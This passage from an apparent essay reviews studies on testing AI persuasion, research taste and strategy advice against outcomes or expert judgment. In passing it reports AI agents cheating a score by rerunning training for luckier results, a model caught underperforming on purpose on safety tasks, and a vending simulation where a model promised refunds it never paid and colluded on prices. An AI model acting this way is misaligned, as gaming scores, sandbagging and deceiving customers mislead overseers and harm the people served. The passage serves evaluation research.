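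A model that changes attitudes well may not be the best at getting people to act. In the petition study, the conditions that most increased support for a petition were not those that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions, though with so few conditions the true figure could be as high as about 0.5. The results for single strategies are more convincing. Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. It raised the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies.

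The two effects also occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A tester who cares about actions but measures opinions is therefore not measuring the effect they care about.

### Predicting which messages work

Established theories have done badly at predicting which messages persuade, which is one reason researchers still need these experiments. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to use methods from persuasion research. Two of these were moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Both did worse than the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Telling the models to provide facts and evidence did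 best, at 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. These differences may partly reflect how well the models carried out each method, so they don't prove that deep canvassing fails when skilled people do it.

Tailoring a message to the listener also helped less than many people had feared. Giving the models information about participants added only 0.4 points on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The much larger 2025 experiments found a clear advantage for conversation, so experiments can conflict even on a simple question.

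The debaters' results provide some evidence about practical expertise. In the first round, nobody told them how persuasive they had been, so they lacked the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. The coaching then showed them how far each past conversation had moved the listener and what the AI would have written instead. They began to use more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). Eight hours may be too little time to learn from such feedback. A more direct test would have professionals rank messages by persuasiveness before an experiment measures their effects.

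Models trained on outcomes predict persuasion somewhat better. For the 2025 study, researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. Using this model to choose among at least 12 replies increased the persuasive effect of two open models by 2.3 points, but that of commercial models by only about 0.6 points.

### From paid participants to voters

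Participants in these studies agree to pay attention, which voters usually don't. American campaigns experimented with AI texting before the 2026 midterm elections, sometimes to persuade voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the chatbots. If everyone who replied moved by 10 points, the average shift across targeted voters would be 0.17 points. With a standard deviation of 25, detecting that shift would take about 340,000 people per group.

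Tadepalli concludes that success in studies has not carried over to the real world. He notes that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weaker evidence than the reply rate, because advertisements are not conversations and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements.

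Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also considers getting people's attention the main obstacle. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods, a useful but limited saving. Attention is less of an obstacle for chatbots that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to one every week, so a company that built political persuasion into its own chatbot would already have an audience.

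### Influence that experiments leave out

The follow-up surveys measured how much of the effect of short conversations remained months later, so they don't show how talking to a chatbot for months would affect people. Claude's advantage in the quiz study faded over repeated questions, perhaps because people learned that its advice was sometimes wrong. But someone who comes to rely on a helpful chatbot might become easier to influence. Researchers could test this by assigning people to different chatbots for a year, though the developers would probably have replaced the models by then.

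An AI might try to change a law by persuading one minister instead of a million voters. With only one minister, there is no comparison group, so if the minister changes course, nobody can know whether the AI was the reason. Average effects from experiments on strangers are a poor guide, because the AI could spend months studying this one person. Researchers could test the AI on former officials playing the minister, but that would be a proxy test, and deliberately pressuring a serving minister would be unethical.

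When people pass on what they have heard, the comparison group may hear the AI's arguments too, which shrinks the measured effect. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning whole towns, but residents of a town resemble each other, so each person surveyed adds less information. If 2% of the variation in attitudes is between towns and researchers survey 1,000 people in each, they need about 51 towns per group to detect a 2-point difference. If an idea spread across a whole country, there would be no separate towns to compare.

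Finally, participants know that they are in a study, and those in Lin and colleagues' experiment also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This can matter, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people are harder to persuade when they think the AI is politically biased. Persuasion might therefore work better when it is hidden than it did in these experiments.

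*AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) describes a simulation of a scam in which a criminal builds trust before asking for money. Participants trusted the chatbot more than the human scammers and were more likely to do what it asked. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), chatbots argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The chatbots could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and later corrections reversed the increase. Researchers who mislead people have a duty to correct them, so they can't ethically measure how long a false belief would last without correction.

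### Where persuasion belongs

There is a strong case for counting persuasion in single conversations as an ability that can be checked by results. Experiments can rank models and compare them with experts without needing a judge as skilled as the AI. Tadepalli calls persuasion a rare "fuzzy" domain in which people can also check evaluations against real-world evidence.

Linch, by contrast, thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in hacking or mathematics. He defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, shaping what people want and inventing new ideologies. Many of the most worrying scenarios involve this broader influence, and a score from a 14-minute chat is only a proxy for it.

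Persuasion can therefore be checked partly by results and partly only by expert judgment. A company can run an experiment to find out within weeks whether its new model is much better than the last one at changing strangers' minds. It still has to rely on expert judgment to assess whether the model could win over a head of government or slowly change what a country believes, and experts' theories have not reliably predicted what works even in a short chat.

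## Judging research questions and choosing experiments

Research taste is the ability to judge well which problems to pursue, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. It is harder to check by results than persuasion, where a speaker can find out afterwards whether the listener's mind changed, because a scientist who turns down a project rarely learns how it would have gone.

Researchers have recently tested AI models' research taste against three standards: the results of the experiments a model chooses, the preferences of experts, and the papers other scientists later published. The best models have beaten experts when judged by experimental results, but the models tested have mostly trailed experts on the other two standards. The results differ partly because the standards measure different parts of taste.

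### Choosing experiments for a fixed problem

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments for a given problem. They wrote eight problems from AI development, in areas such as selecting training data, fine-tuning models and making models resist hostile prompts. They keep the details secret so that future models can't learn the solutions in training.

A model might do well on such problems only because it writes good code, so Jaffe and Sherburn split the work. The model under test, the Researcher, describes experiments in words and may not write or run the code for them. A second AI, the Coder, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether its instructions come from a human or a model. The Researcher may use one graphics processor (GPU) for 40 hours, within 120 hours overall. It gets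 each attempt's score on practice data, but its final score comes from other data that it never sees.

For the human baseline, 24 people with relevant research experience took the Researcher's place, with the same Coder and budgets. Some had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They had 4 to 16 paid hours to read about the field beforehand, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline.

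Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much GPU time each side needed:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach a score / model's GPU hours to reach the same score

The score in question is the final score of whichever side did worse. If an expert reaches a final score after 40 hours and a model reaches the same score in 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2x. OpenAI's older model o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, which means experts matched its final score in about 7% of its budget, or less than three hours.

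The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3x, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. That corresponds to reaching the expert's final score in about 17 hours. The interval is wide because a model's lead varies greatly between problems and there were only eight problems, one of which Opus 5.5 refused to work on. The comparison put the model at a disadvantage in one respect, because it set the average of several runs against the best human attempt. But only about three people tried each problem, so the best attempt may have fallen well short of what the world's best researcher would achieve. The result is good evidence that Opus 5.5 beats capable experts at this work, but weaker evidence that it is superhuman.

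The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, measured against the experts' scores, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. A score of 0 stands for a deliberately weak solution and 1 for the expert's final result.

| GPU hours | Expert | Model A | Model B |
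|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Compute multiplier | 1x | 2x | 4x |

Model B ends only 9% higher than model A but has twice the multiplier. Progress slows late in a run, so a small lead saves many hours. The recent acceleration therefore means models reach a good result much sooner, not that their final results are improving any faster.

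### Is it taste or optimization?

Jaffe and Sherburn count picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but TasteVal gives the Researcher a problem that comes with a score. They also chose problems with quick feedback. Scoring an attempt usually takes less than ten minutes, and the score contains little noise. A critic could reasonably say that TasteVal measures optimization, the skill of raising a given score, rather than taste.

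The experiments partly support the critic. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Some followed a known recipe, some combined known methods, and a few modified one of those methods, but none contained a component new to the literature. A search through about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs found none either. However, 20% of the human experts' submissions followed known recipes, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one, so the humans invented nothing either. Invention may not improve results on these problems, or within the 40-hour limit.

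Outside a benchmark, researchers usually have to devise their own measure of progress. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the problems. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, either drop could be due to chance. The experts had also worked with the score visible, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with experts under the same conditions. Still, a model whose multiplier halves when the score is hidden would be less useful for most research than we would expect from its original multiplier.

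The models were also worse than the best humans at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts first repeated one experiment to see how much its score varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments, so it risked mistaking chance for improvement. If an experiment's scores have a standard deviation of one point across repeated runs, and a researcher tries 20 useless changes once each, the best of them will look almost two points better on average.

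Interpreting results is also part of research taste, and it can be scored. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier experiments in the same run. Predicting no change from one experiment to the next gives an error of 0.61 on their scale, and about 0.21 is unavoidable noise. Models have closed half of the gap between those two figures. A researcher who can foresee an experiment's result doesn't need to run it, and these forecasts can be checked within hours.

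The objection seems right about the name, but the skill still seems important, because GPU time is expensive and someone who wastes less of it gets further. Jaffe and Sherburn themselves attribute most of the progress to "shallow and moderate optimization", and think progress may slow if further gains require new ideas. They add that the multiplier may grow at a different rate in frontier laboratories, which run experiments in parallel on far more than one GPU.

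### Research with a numeric target

Some research on making AI safer can also be scored. Public benchmarks measure known faults of language models, such as deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten such faults in small models. The work was part of a fellowship program at Anthropic, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed.

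For comparison, 28 researchers supplied 30 ideas covering seven of these faults. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had published on one of the faults, and each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

This doesn't show that the agents had better ideas, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans never saw a result and could not revise their ideas. Being unable to revise was especially damaging because the score multiplied the gains on several benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. People who could run their method once would have noticed the failure and tried to fix it.

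The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by noise, the best would look about 2.6 standard deviations better than it really was. Humans had only about four ideas per fault, and the best of four equally good ideas would look about one standard deviation better. Some of the agents seem to have understood this. In 26 of the 39 methods that Chen and colleagues confirmed as cheating, the agents trained the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. The improvement was not all luck, since the best methods also reduced every fault on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But that comparison was with the untrained model, not the humans' methods.

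A better test of human taste came from 60 further runs. Agents started from one of the human ideas in half of them and chose their own direction in the rest. Both groups did about equally well. All the runs began with the same survey of the literature, so the result shows only that an expert's advice on where to start added little to the research already surveyed.

The results also contain a specification gap. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, and the ten winning methods all passed. Yet the score for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop alone was small enough to be chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall only about one time in a thousand. Because the check was applied to each method separately, it could not detect a decline that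 they all shared.

In an earlier project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that AI agents could outperform human researchers on another problem with a score, training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. They hope that handing over such problems will give people more time for vaguer and riskier ideas. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls these "number-go-up tasks" and notes that people must still decide which numbers are worth raising. Some questions are hard to turn into a number, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. A poor score can also mislead, because a model may do badly on purpose. frmsaul notes that OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra doing this on safety research tasks.

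### Asking experts which proposal is better

When a proposal has no numeric target, testers can ask experts to judge it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this for AI safety research. An AI model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

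Before any discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. When a researcher felt strongly confident in a judgment after discussion, researchers outside that discussion agreed with it 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which the confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often a proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 of the proposals, and they estimate that other experts agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. A test made this way covers the choices that experts find clearest, so it provides little evidence about performance on the close calls, where most experts would want advice.

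Claude Fable 5 agreed with the label on 60% of the pairs, the best result of 19 models. The standard error of such a figure is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) ≈ 5.1 percentage points

so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. The human figure comes from 85 pairs and has an interval from about 68% to 86%. The 17-point gap is therefore probably real, but it could be as small as 4 points or as large as 30. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the same proposal can appear in up to ten pairs.

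Fable 5 may have done no better than guessing. If 19 models all guessed at random and independently, the best of them would score almost 60% on average. Two other results suggest that it had some skill. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That implies it got only about four right out of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. The instructions told the researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models saw these instructions too but often judged by it anyway, so some of the gap between models and experts may come from a misunderstanding of the task. The experts could also talk to each other, while each model judged alone.

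A judge with better taste than the experts would lose points wherever they erred, like the perfect system in the diagnosis example. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really would lead to better research, and that experts recognize it independently of each other with probability a. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77

which gives a ≈ 0.87. A judge who was always right would then match the labels only 87% of the time, and one who was right 95% of the time would score about 83%. If models ever score above 87%, it will probably be because they share the experts' mistakes.

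The assumption of independence is generous because researchers from the same few programs may share blind spots, which we can't detect from the 77% figure. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that they use human judgment as ground truth because they have nothing better.

They also recorded the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed, and used an AI model to sort the reasons. The right-hand column of the table adds what might settle each kind of disagreement.

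| Reason for disagreement | Share | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how widely a technique will work | 23% | An experiment |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% | Perhaps nothing |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
| Unclear text, or doubt about whether it answered the question | 11% | Clearer writing |
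| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | A literature search |
| Other | 19% | |

Only about a fifth of the disagreements were clearly about values. The largest group was about facts that someone could in principle establish, so testers could score part of this judgment by results. They could ask models and experts to predict whether proposed techniques will work, then test some of those techniques.

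AI models are not yet consistent enough to do the grading, though using them would be much cheaper. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports tests of six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Changing a few words in the instructions could shift a model's accuracy at picking the more novel of two ideas by more than 50 percentage points. The labels in that test came from conference reviewers, as did the labels in *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) for 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers. Both tests therefore include any mistakes the reviewers made.

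Judges might be more reliable if they had worked on the problem themselves. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents tackled a question that experts had already spent months answering, and those experts reviewed the result. Such reviewers know where the difficulties are, but they may prefer the approach they took themselves, and these reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work. The study covered only two papers because each review takes so much effort.

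### Good designs for weaker questions

SnyderBench, a test from *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), separates the quality of a research question from the quality of the plan for answering it. Hall and Myers asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Doctoral candidates and AI models then judged pairs, each containing an AI proposal and a condensed version of a highly cited paper by James Snyder, a leading political scientist and Hall's former advisor. Without knowing the sources, they chose which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach more about something important.

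Early models usually compared states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Models from 2026 looked for natural experiments, in which something close to chance decides who is affected, and graders mostly preferred their designs. OpenAI's Astra 6.2 won 93% of its comparisons on design, according to a report on the Chinese news site DoNews (杨, 2026, *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*). In the same report, only Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder on the value of the question, and no OpenAI model won even half of its comparisons on that measure.

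The AI's advantage in design is partly due to the age of Snyder's papers, many of which are decades old, since standards for this kind of study have risen. No one carried out the AI's studies, so a design that reads well might fail for lack of data. But trained readers can point to definite flaws in a design, much as biologists can point to a wrong quantity in a laboratory plan. Testers could also check designs by results, by using them to estimate effects that randomized trials have already measured.

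The verdicts on questions are much harder to interpret, because the human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were good. Still, most of the models won less than half the time, and they should have won about half if the verdicts were random, so the graders as a group did lean towards Snyder's questions. That may reflect his taste, or it may be because Hall and Myers picked his highly cited papers and compared them with every usable proposal the models wrote. It would be fairer to compare the models with all the ideas Snyder had in a year, including those he dropped.

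The result for Fable 5.1 also needs to be replicated. If all 19 models were exactly as good as Snyder at choosing questions, there would be about a 38% chance that at least one would appear significantly better at the usual 5% level. The newer Fable 5.2 did not clearly beat him on the same test.

Hall and Myers wanted to test models' taste in a messier field than AI development. METR has also begun testing "fuzzier" skills, such as rating critiques of philosophical arguments. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question in politics is a meaningful target, or whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. If a question's value depends on who asked it, a blind comparison can't capture that value, and no improvement in the models would make them superhuman at it. The simpler explanation is that a question's importance depends on what each reader cares about, as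 with which theorems are worth proving.

### Matching next year's papers

Published papers record what a research community chose to work on, and testers can use them without recruiting judges. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then compared the proposals with about 11,600 papers from the first eight months of 2026.

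Each proposal is scored on both the sources it cites and the idea it puts forward. For ideas, an AI judge compares five parts, including the problem, the proposed approach and the research plan. Rarer matches count for more. If a fraction p of human papers share a part with some similar human paper, a match on that part has a weight of −log₂ p. In research on machine learning systems, 28% of papers share a problem with another paper and 4% share an approach, so the weights are about 1.8 and 4.6.

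The 2026 papers also set the human level, measured by how well they match each other. The AI proposals reached about 26% of that level on sources and 18% on ideas. Having the AI write many more proposals helped only a little.

Low scores of this kind don't establish poor taste. A proposal for something the field will take up in 2028 would match no papers from 2026 and score the same as a worthless one, while a proposal that follows a passing fashion would match dozens. To address this, Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers rate 192 documents, half proposals and half papers, without knowing which were which. The table shows each model's ratings beside its score for matching ideas in machine learning systems, in the version of the test where agents received topics and could read each other's earlier work.

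| Source | Match with the ideas of 2026 papers | Reviewers' overall rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.0% | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.3% | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.5% | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.3% | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.9% | 46.9 |
| The 2026 papers | 13.6% | 49.5 |

Ranking the six models by matching score gives almost exactly the reverse of ranking them by the reviewers' ratings. Anyone who chose a research assistant by its matching score would have picked the model whose proposals the reviewers liked least. The exact order may not hold up, because the reviewers saw only 16 proposals per model. The comparison also included none of the strongest models of late 2026.

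Zhong and colleagues nevertheless believe that the unmatched proposals are weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. Reviewers scored AI proposals 54 out of 100 for expected success when the proposals matched a paper, and 47 when they didn't. This is some evidence for that view, but the reviewers are experts who share the field's outlook, and nobody ran the experiments. The human papers averaged 71, but they had an advantage because ideas that fail in practice seldom become papers. The AI proposals had not been through that filter. Reviewers also recognized 86% of the AI proposals as AI work, so the reviews were not fully blind in practice.

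Zhong and colleagues conclude that models find the right directions but fail to turn them into the right approaches. This looks like the opposite of the result in political science, where the models' designs were better than their questions. Much of the conflict comes from the scoring. A problem usually has many workable solutions, so two good researchers can choose the same problem and different approaches. One 2026 paper deals with models that keep some of their components in slow storage and lose time fetching them. The human team retrained the part that selects components to reuse recent ones. An AI proposed leaving the model unchanged, predicting which components it would need, and fetching them early. IdeaTaste counts this as a mismatch in approach, though only an experiment could show which idea works better.

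Other tests use citations. *TastyBench* asked models to predict how fast papers would collect citations and found that they did badly, though its creators suspect that citations are a flawed measure. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) combines seven measures of a paper's standing into one index for six disciplines, from physics to finance. Citations are outcomes that can be counted without expert judgment, but they measure how much attention a paper attracts, which also depends on the fame of its authors and the size of its field. Predicting them is therefore a proxy test for taste. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) avoids this problem by describing which of two plausible directions a model prefers, without calling either choice better.

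### How far results can decide

Results can be used to check how well an AI chooses and interprets experiments, once someone has fixed a problem and a score that people trust. They can also be used to check how well it chooses problems, if the tester starts from a broad enough goal. A team that wants to make one small model less deceptive has already chosen its problem, so it only has to choose a training method to test. For a company that wants its next model to be better overall, working on deception is one of many options, and the company could judge that choice by how the model turns out.

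Such a test would be slow and very expensive. The company would have to fund research programs recommended by an AI and others recommended by its best scientists, and it would need many of each, because one program can succeed by luck. If half of the AI's programs succeeded and 30% of the scientists' did, the company would need about 90 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large laboratory might be able to run that many small projects lasting a few weeks, but it could hardly test that many major decisions, which are where it most wants good taste.

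Larger goals also have less reliable scores. A company can use today's benchmarks to measure whether a model deceives people. But the reason to choose one line of safety research over another is to make future models safe, and the company can't yet measure whether today's work will do that. It still has to ask experts which line to choose, and they agreed with each other 53% of the time before discussion.

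## Strategy and policy advice, where outcomes are late and counterfactual

A large laboratory can fund two competing lines of research and see which one works, but a government can't test a decision to join a military alliance this way. If it joins and the country prospers, nobody observes how the country would have done outside the alliance. The success may also be luck, and a good plan may fail because officials carry it out badly. The results may take 20 years to become clear, and by then nobody will be using the AI model that gave the advice.

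### How many decisions it takes to recognize a good adviser

Suppose each major decision has two options, one of them better. A good adviser picks the better option 60% of the time, and a useless one picks it 50% of the time. Suppose also that a tester eventually learns which option was better. For an 80% chance of telling the good adviser from a useless one at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs

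n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1)² ≈ 194 independent decisions.

The two square roots measure how much luck affects a single decision for each adviser, and 0.1 is the difference between 60% and 50%. At four major decisions a year, the test takes about 48 years.

A four-year term contains only 16 such decisions. The useless adviser has a 23% chance of getting ten or more right, and the good adviser has a 28% chance of getting eight or fewer right. On average, four or five of every 20 useless advisers would finish the term with an impressive record.

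In practice, the tester rarely learns which option was better. The table shows what happens with poorer information.

| What the tester learns about each decision | Decisions needed | Years at four a year |
|---|---|---|
| Which option was better | 194 | 48 |
| Only whether the policy succeeded | about 4,900 | about 1,200 |
| Only the opinion of an expert who is right 55% of the time | about 19,600 | about 4,900 |

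The second row assumes that the better option succeeds 60% of the time and the worse one 40%, because of luck and execution. The good adviser's policies then succeed 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and the useless adviser's succeed 50% of the time. In the third row, the expert approves of the good adviser's choices only 51% of the time. All three rows treat the decisions as independent, but one recession can ruin a dozen policies at once, so the real numbers would be higher.

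### Tetlock's political experts

An accuracy of 55% may sound unrealistically low for an expert. In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock published a study of 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Over about two decades they made more than 82,000 forecasts. Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's government would spend more, less or about the same.

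On average, the experts were hardly more accurate than someone who gave every answer the same probability, and simple rules that extrapolated recent trends predicted better than they did. Specialists did little better on their own region than well-read outsiders. Experts who explained everything with one big theory did worse than those who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves. The experts journalists consulted most were, if anything, less accurate than the rest.

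Someone who grades a policy proposal has to predict what would happen with and without it. If experts predict this poorly, their grades are weak evidence of which proposal is better. The study also suggests that testers should not choose graders for their fame or confidence. Graders with good forecasting records would be better, although those records mostly cover questions that resolved within months.

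Expert grades can still be useful despite Tetlock's results, because experts can reject many bad proposals. An economist can easily see that a budget doesn't add up, and a lawyer can see that a plan would break a treaty. Experts are much less reliable at choosing between two competent proposals, and they would need to make that choice well to recognize a superhuman adviser.

### A trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs

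Business advice is easier to test, because there are many businesses and their profits can be measured. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4 for advice over WhatsApp. The others received a standard business guide, which earlier research suggested would have almost no effect. The researchers then surveyed the owners about their revenue and profits four times over two months.

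The trial showed no clear average effect. The estimated gain was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16. With that much uncertainty, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.16 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

The average also combined two opposite effects. Owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median gained about 15% from the assistant, while the others lost about 8%. Both groups asked similar questions, received similar advice and were about equally likely to act on it. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, and the groups differed in which ones they followed. The weaker performers more often followed generic advice to cut prices and advertise, which can reduce revenue and raise costs. The stronger ones found ideas that suited their business, such as another source of power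 during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

Otis and colleagues planned the comparison between the two groups in advance, but their explanation for the result comes from an exploratory analysis of the messages and surveys. If that explanation is right, the trial measured the owners' judgment as much as the assistant's. To test the advice alone, researchers could pick one of the assistant's suggestions at random for each owner and pay the owner to carry it out. But clients have to choose among suggestions in practice too, so a company that wants to know whether a product helps should measure the effect of the advice and the client's choices together.

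The trial tested a model from 2023, and AI has improved greatly since. Two months is also too short to judge advice about training staff or building a reputation. An owner who cuts prices may gain customers at first but later go bankrupt.

### Simulated businesses and war games

A simulation can run a year in a few hours, then rerun the same year with a different adviser, so testers can observe the counterfactual outcome. In Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, an AI model runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and answering customers. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 on average over a simulated year.

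Some of the model's methods would have been riskier in a real business. It promised refunds it never paid, and in a version with several competing machines it arranged with its rivals to keep prices high. A real business might have faced public complaints from customers or a fine from a regulator, but the simulation included neither, so dishonesty was profitable. An adviser that learns from a simulator with specification gaps like this may learn to exploit them.

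The human baseline for these tests is also weak. In the first version of Vending-Bench, one person played once, for five hours, and finished with $844, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200. Success in the simulation didn't guarantee success outside it. In 2025 a later model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small, real shop in Anthropic's office and lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees discounts when they asked.

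The results of war games depend even more on the rules. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the results of 21 simulated crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. Adding a deadline, a small change to the rules, made GPT-5.2 play much more aggressively.

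The winner of such a game is the better strategist only if the rules are realistic, for example about whether a nuclear threat makes an opponent retreat. There have been too few nuclear crises to check that rule. Many professional war games use human umpires to decide what each move achieves, so the test depends on expert judgment again. Testers could run the same strategy under many plausible sets of rules, and a strategy that won under nearly all of them would deserve more trust. But all the sets could leave out the same thing, as every version of a vending simulation might leave out the regulator.

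### Past decisions with missing outcomes

Testers can also ask an AI what it would have done in thousands of past cases, but they know only what happened after the choice someone actually made. In a 2018 paper, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied this problem in bail decisions. A judge in New York decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, based mainly on how likely the defendant is to return to court. If a judge jails someone whom an algorithm would have released, nobody knows whether that person would have returned.

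If jailed defendants had been released, they might not have behaved like the released defendants with similar records. The judge may have jailed them because of something the records don't show, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

Some judges are stricter than others, and chance largely decides which judge gets a case, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers' remedy uses this. The tester takes the defendants whom the lenient judges released, whose outcomes are known, and lets the algorithm jail more of them until it is as strict as the strict judges.

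| Who decides about 100 similar defendants | Jailed | Released | Released defendants who miss court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 20 | 80 | 15 |
| Lenient judge, then the algorithm | 20 | 80 | 11 |

The strict judge prevents three missed court dates by jailing ten more people, and the algorithm prevents seven by jailing the same number. The tester can calculate both figures without guessing what any jailed person would have done.

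In the real data, the algorithm also chose better than the stricter judges. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that it could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. These larger estimates involve releasing people whom judges had jailed. The remedy works only for jailing people whom judges had released, so the estimates need an extra assumption. Judges may also care about things the score omits, such as whether a defendant has children to look after.

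The remedy requires many similar cases and something close to random assignment. Loan applications and some medical decisions may meet both conditions. Foreign policy meets neither, because there are few similar crises and they are not randomly assigned to cautious and aggressive presidents.

### Blind comparison of professional work

When testers have no outcome to measure, they can at least ask experts to judge the work under controlled conditions. *GDPval*, an OpenAI study by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), did this with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task is a request, usually with reference files, for a product such as a legal memo, a spreadsheet or a slide presentation. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

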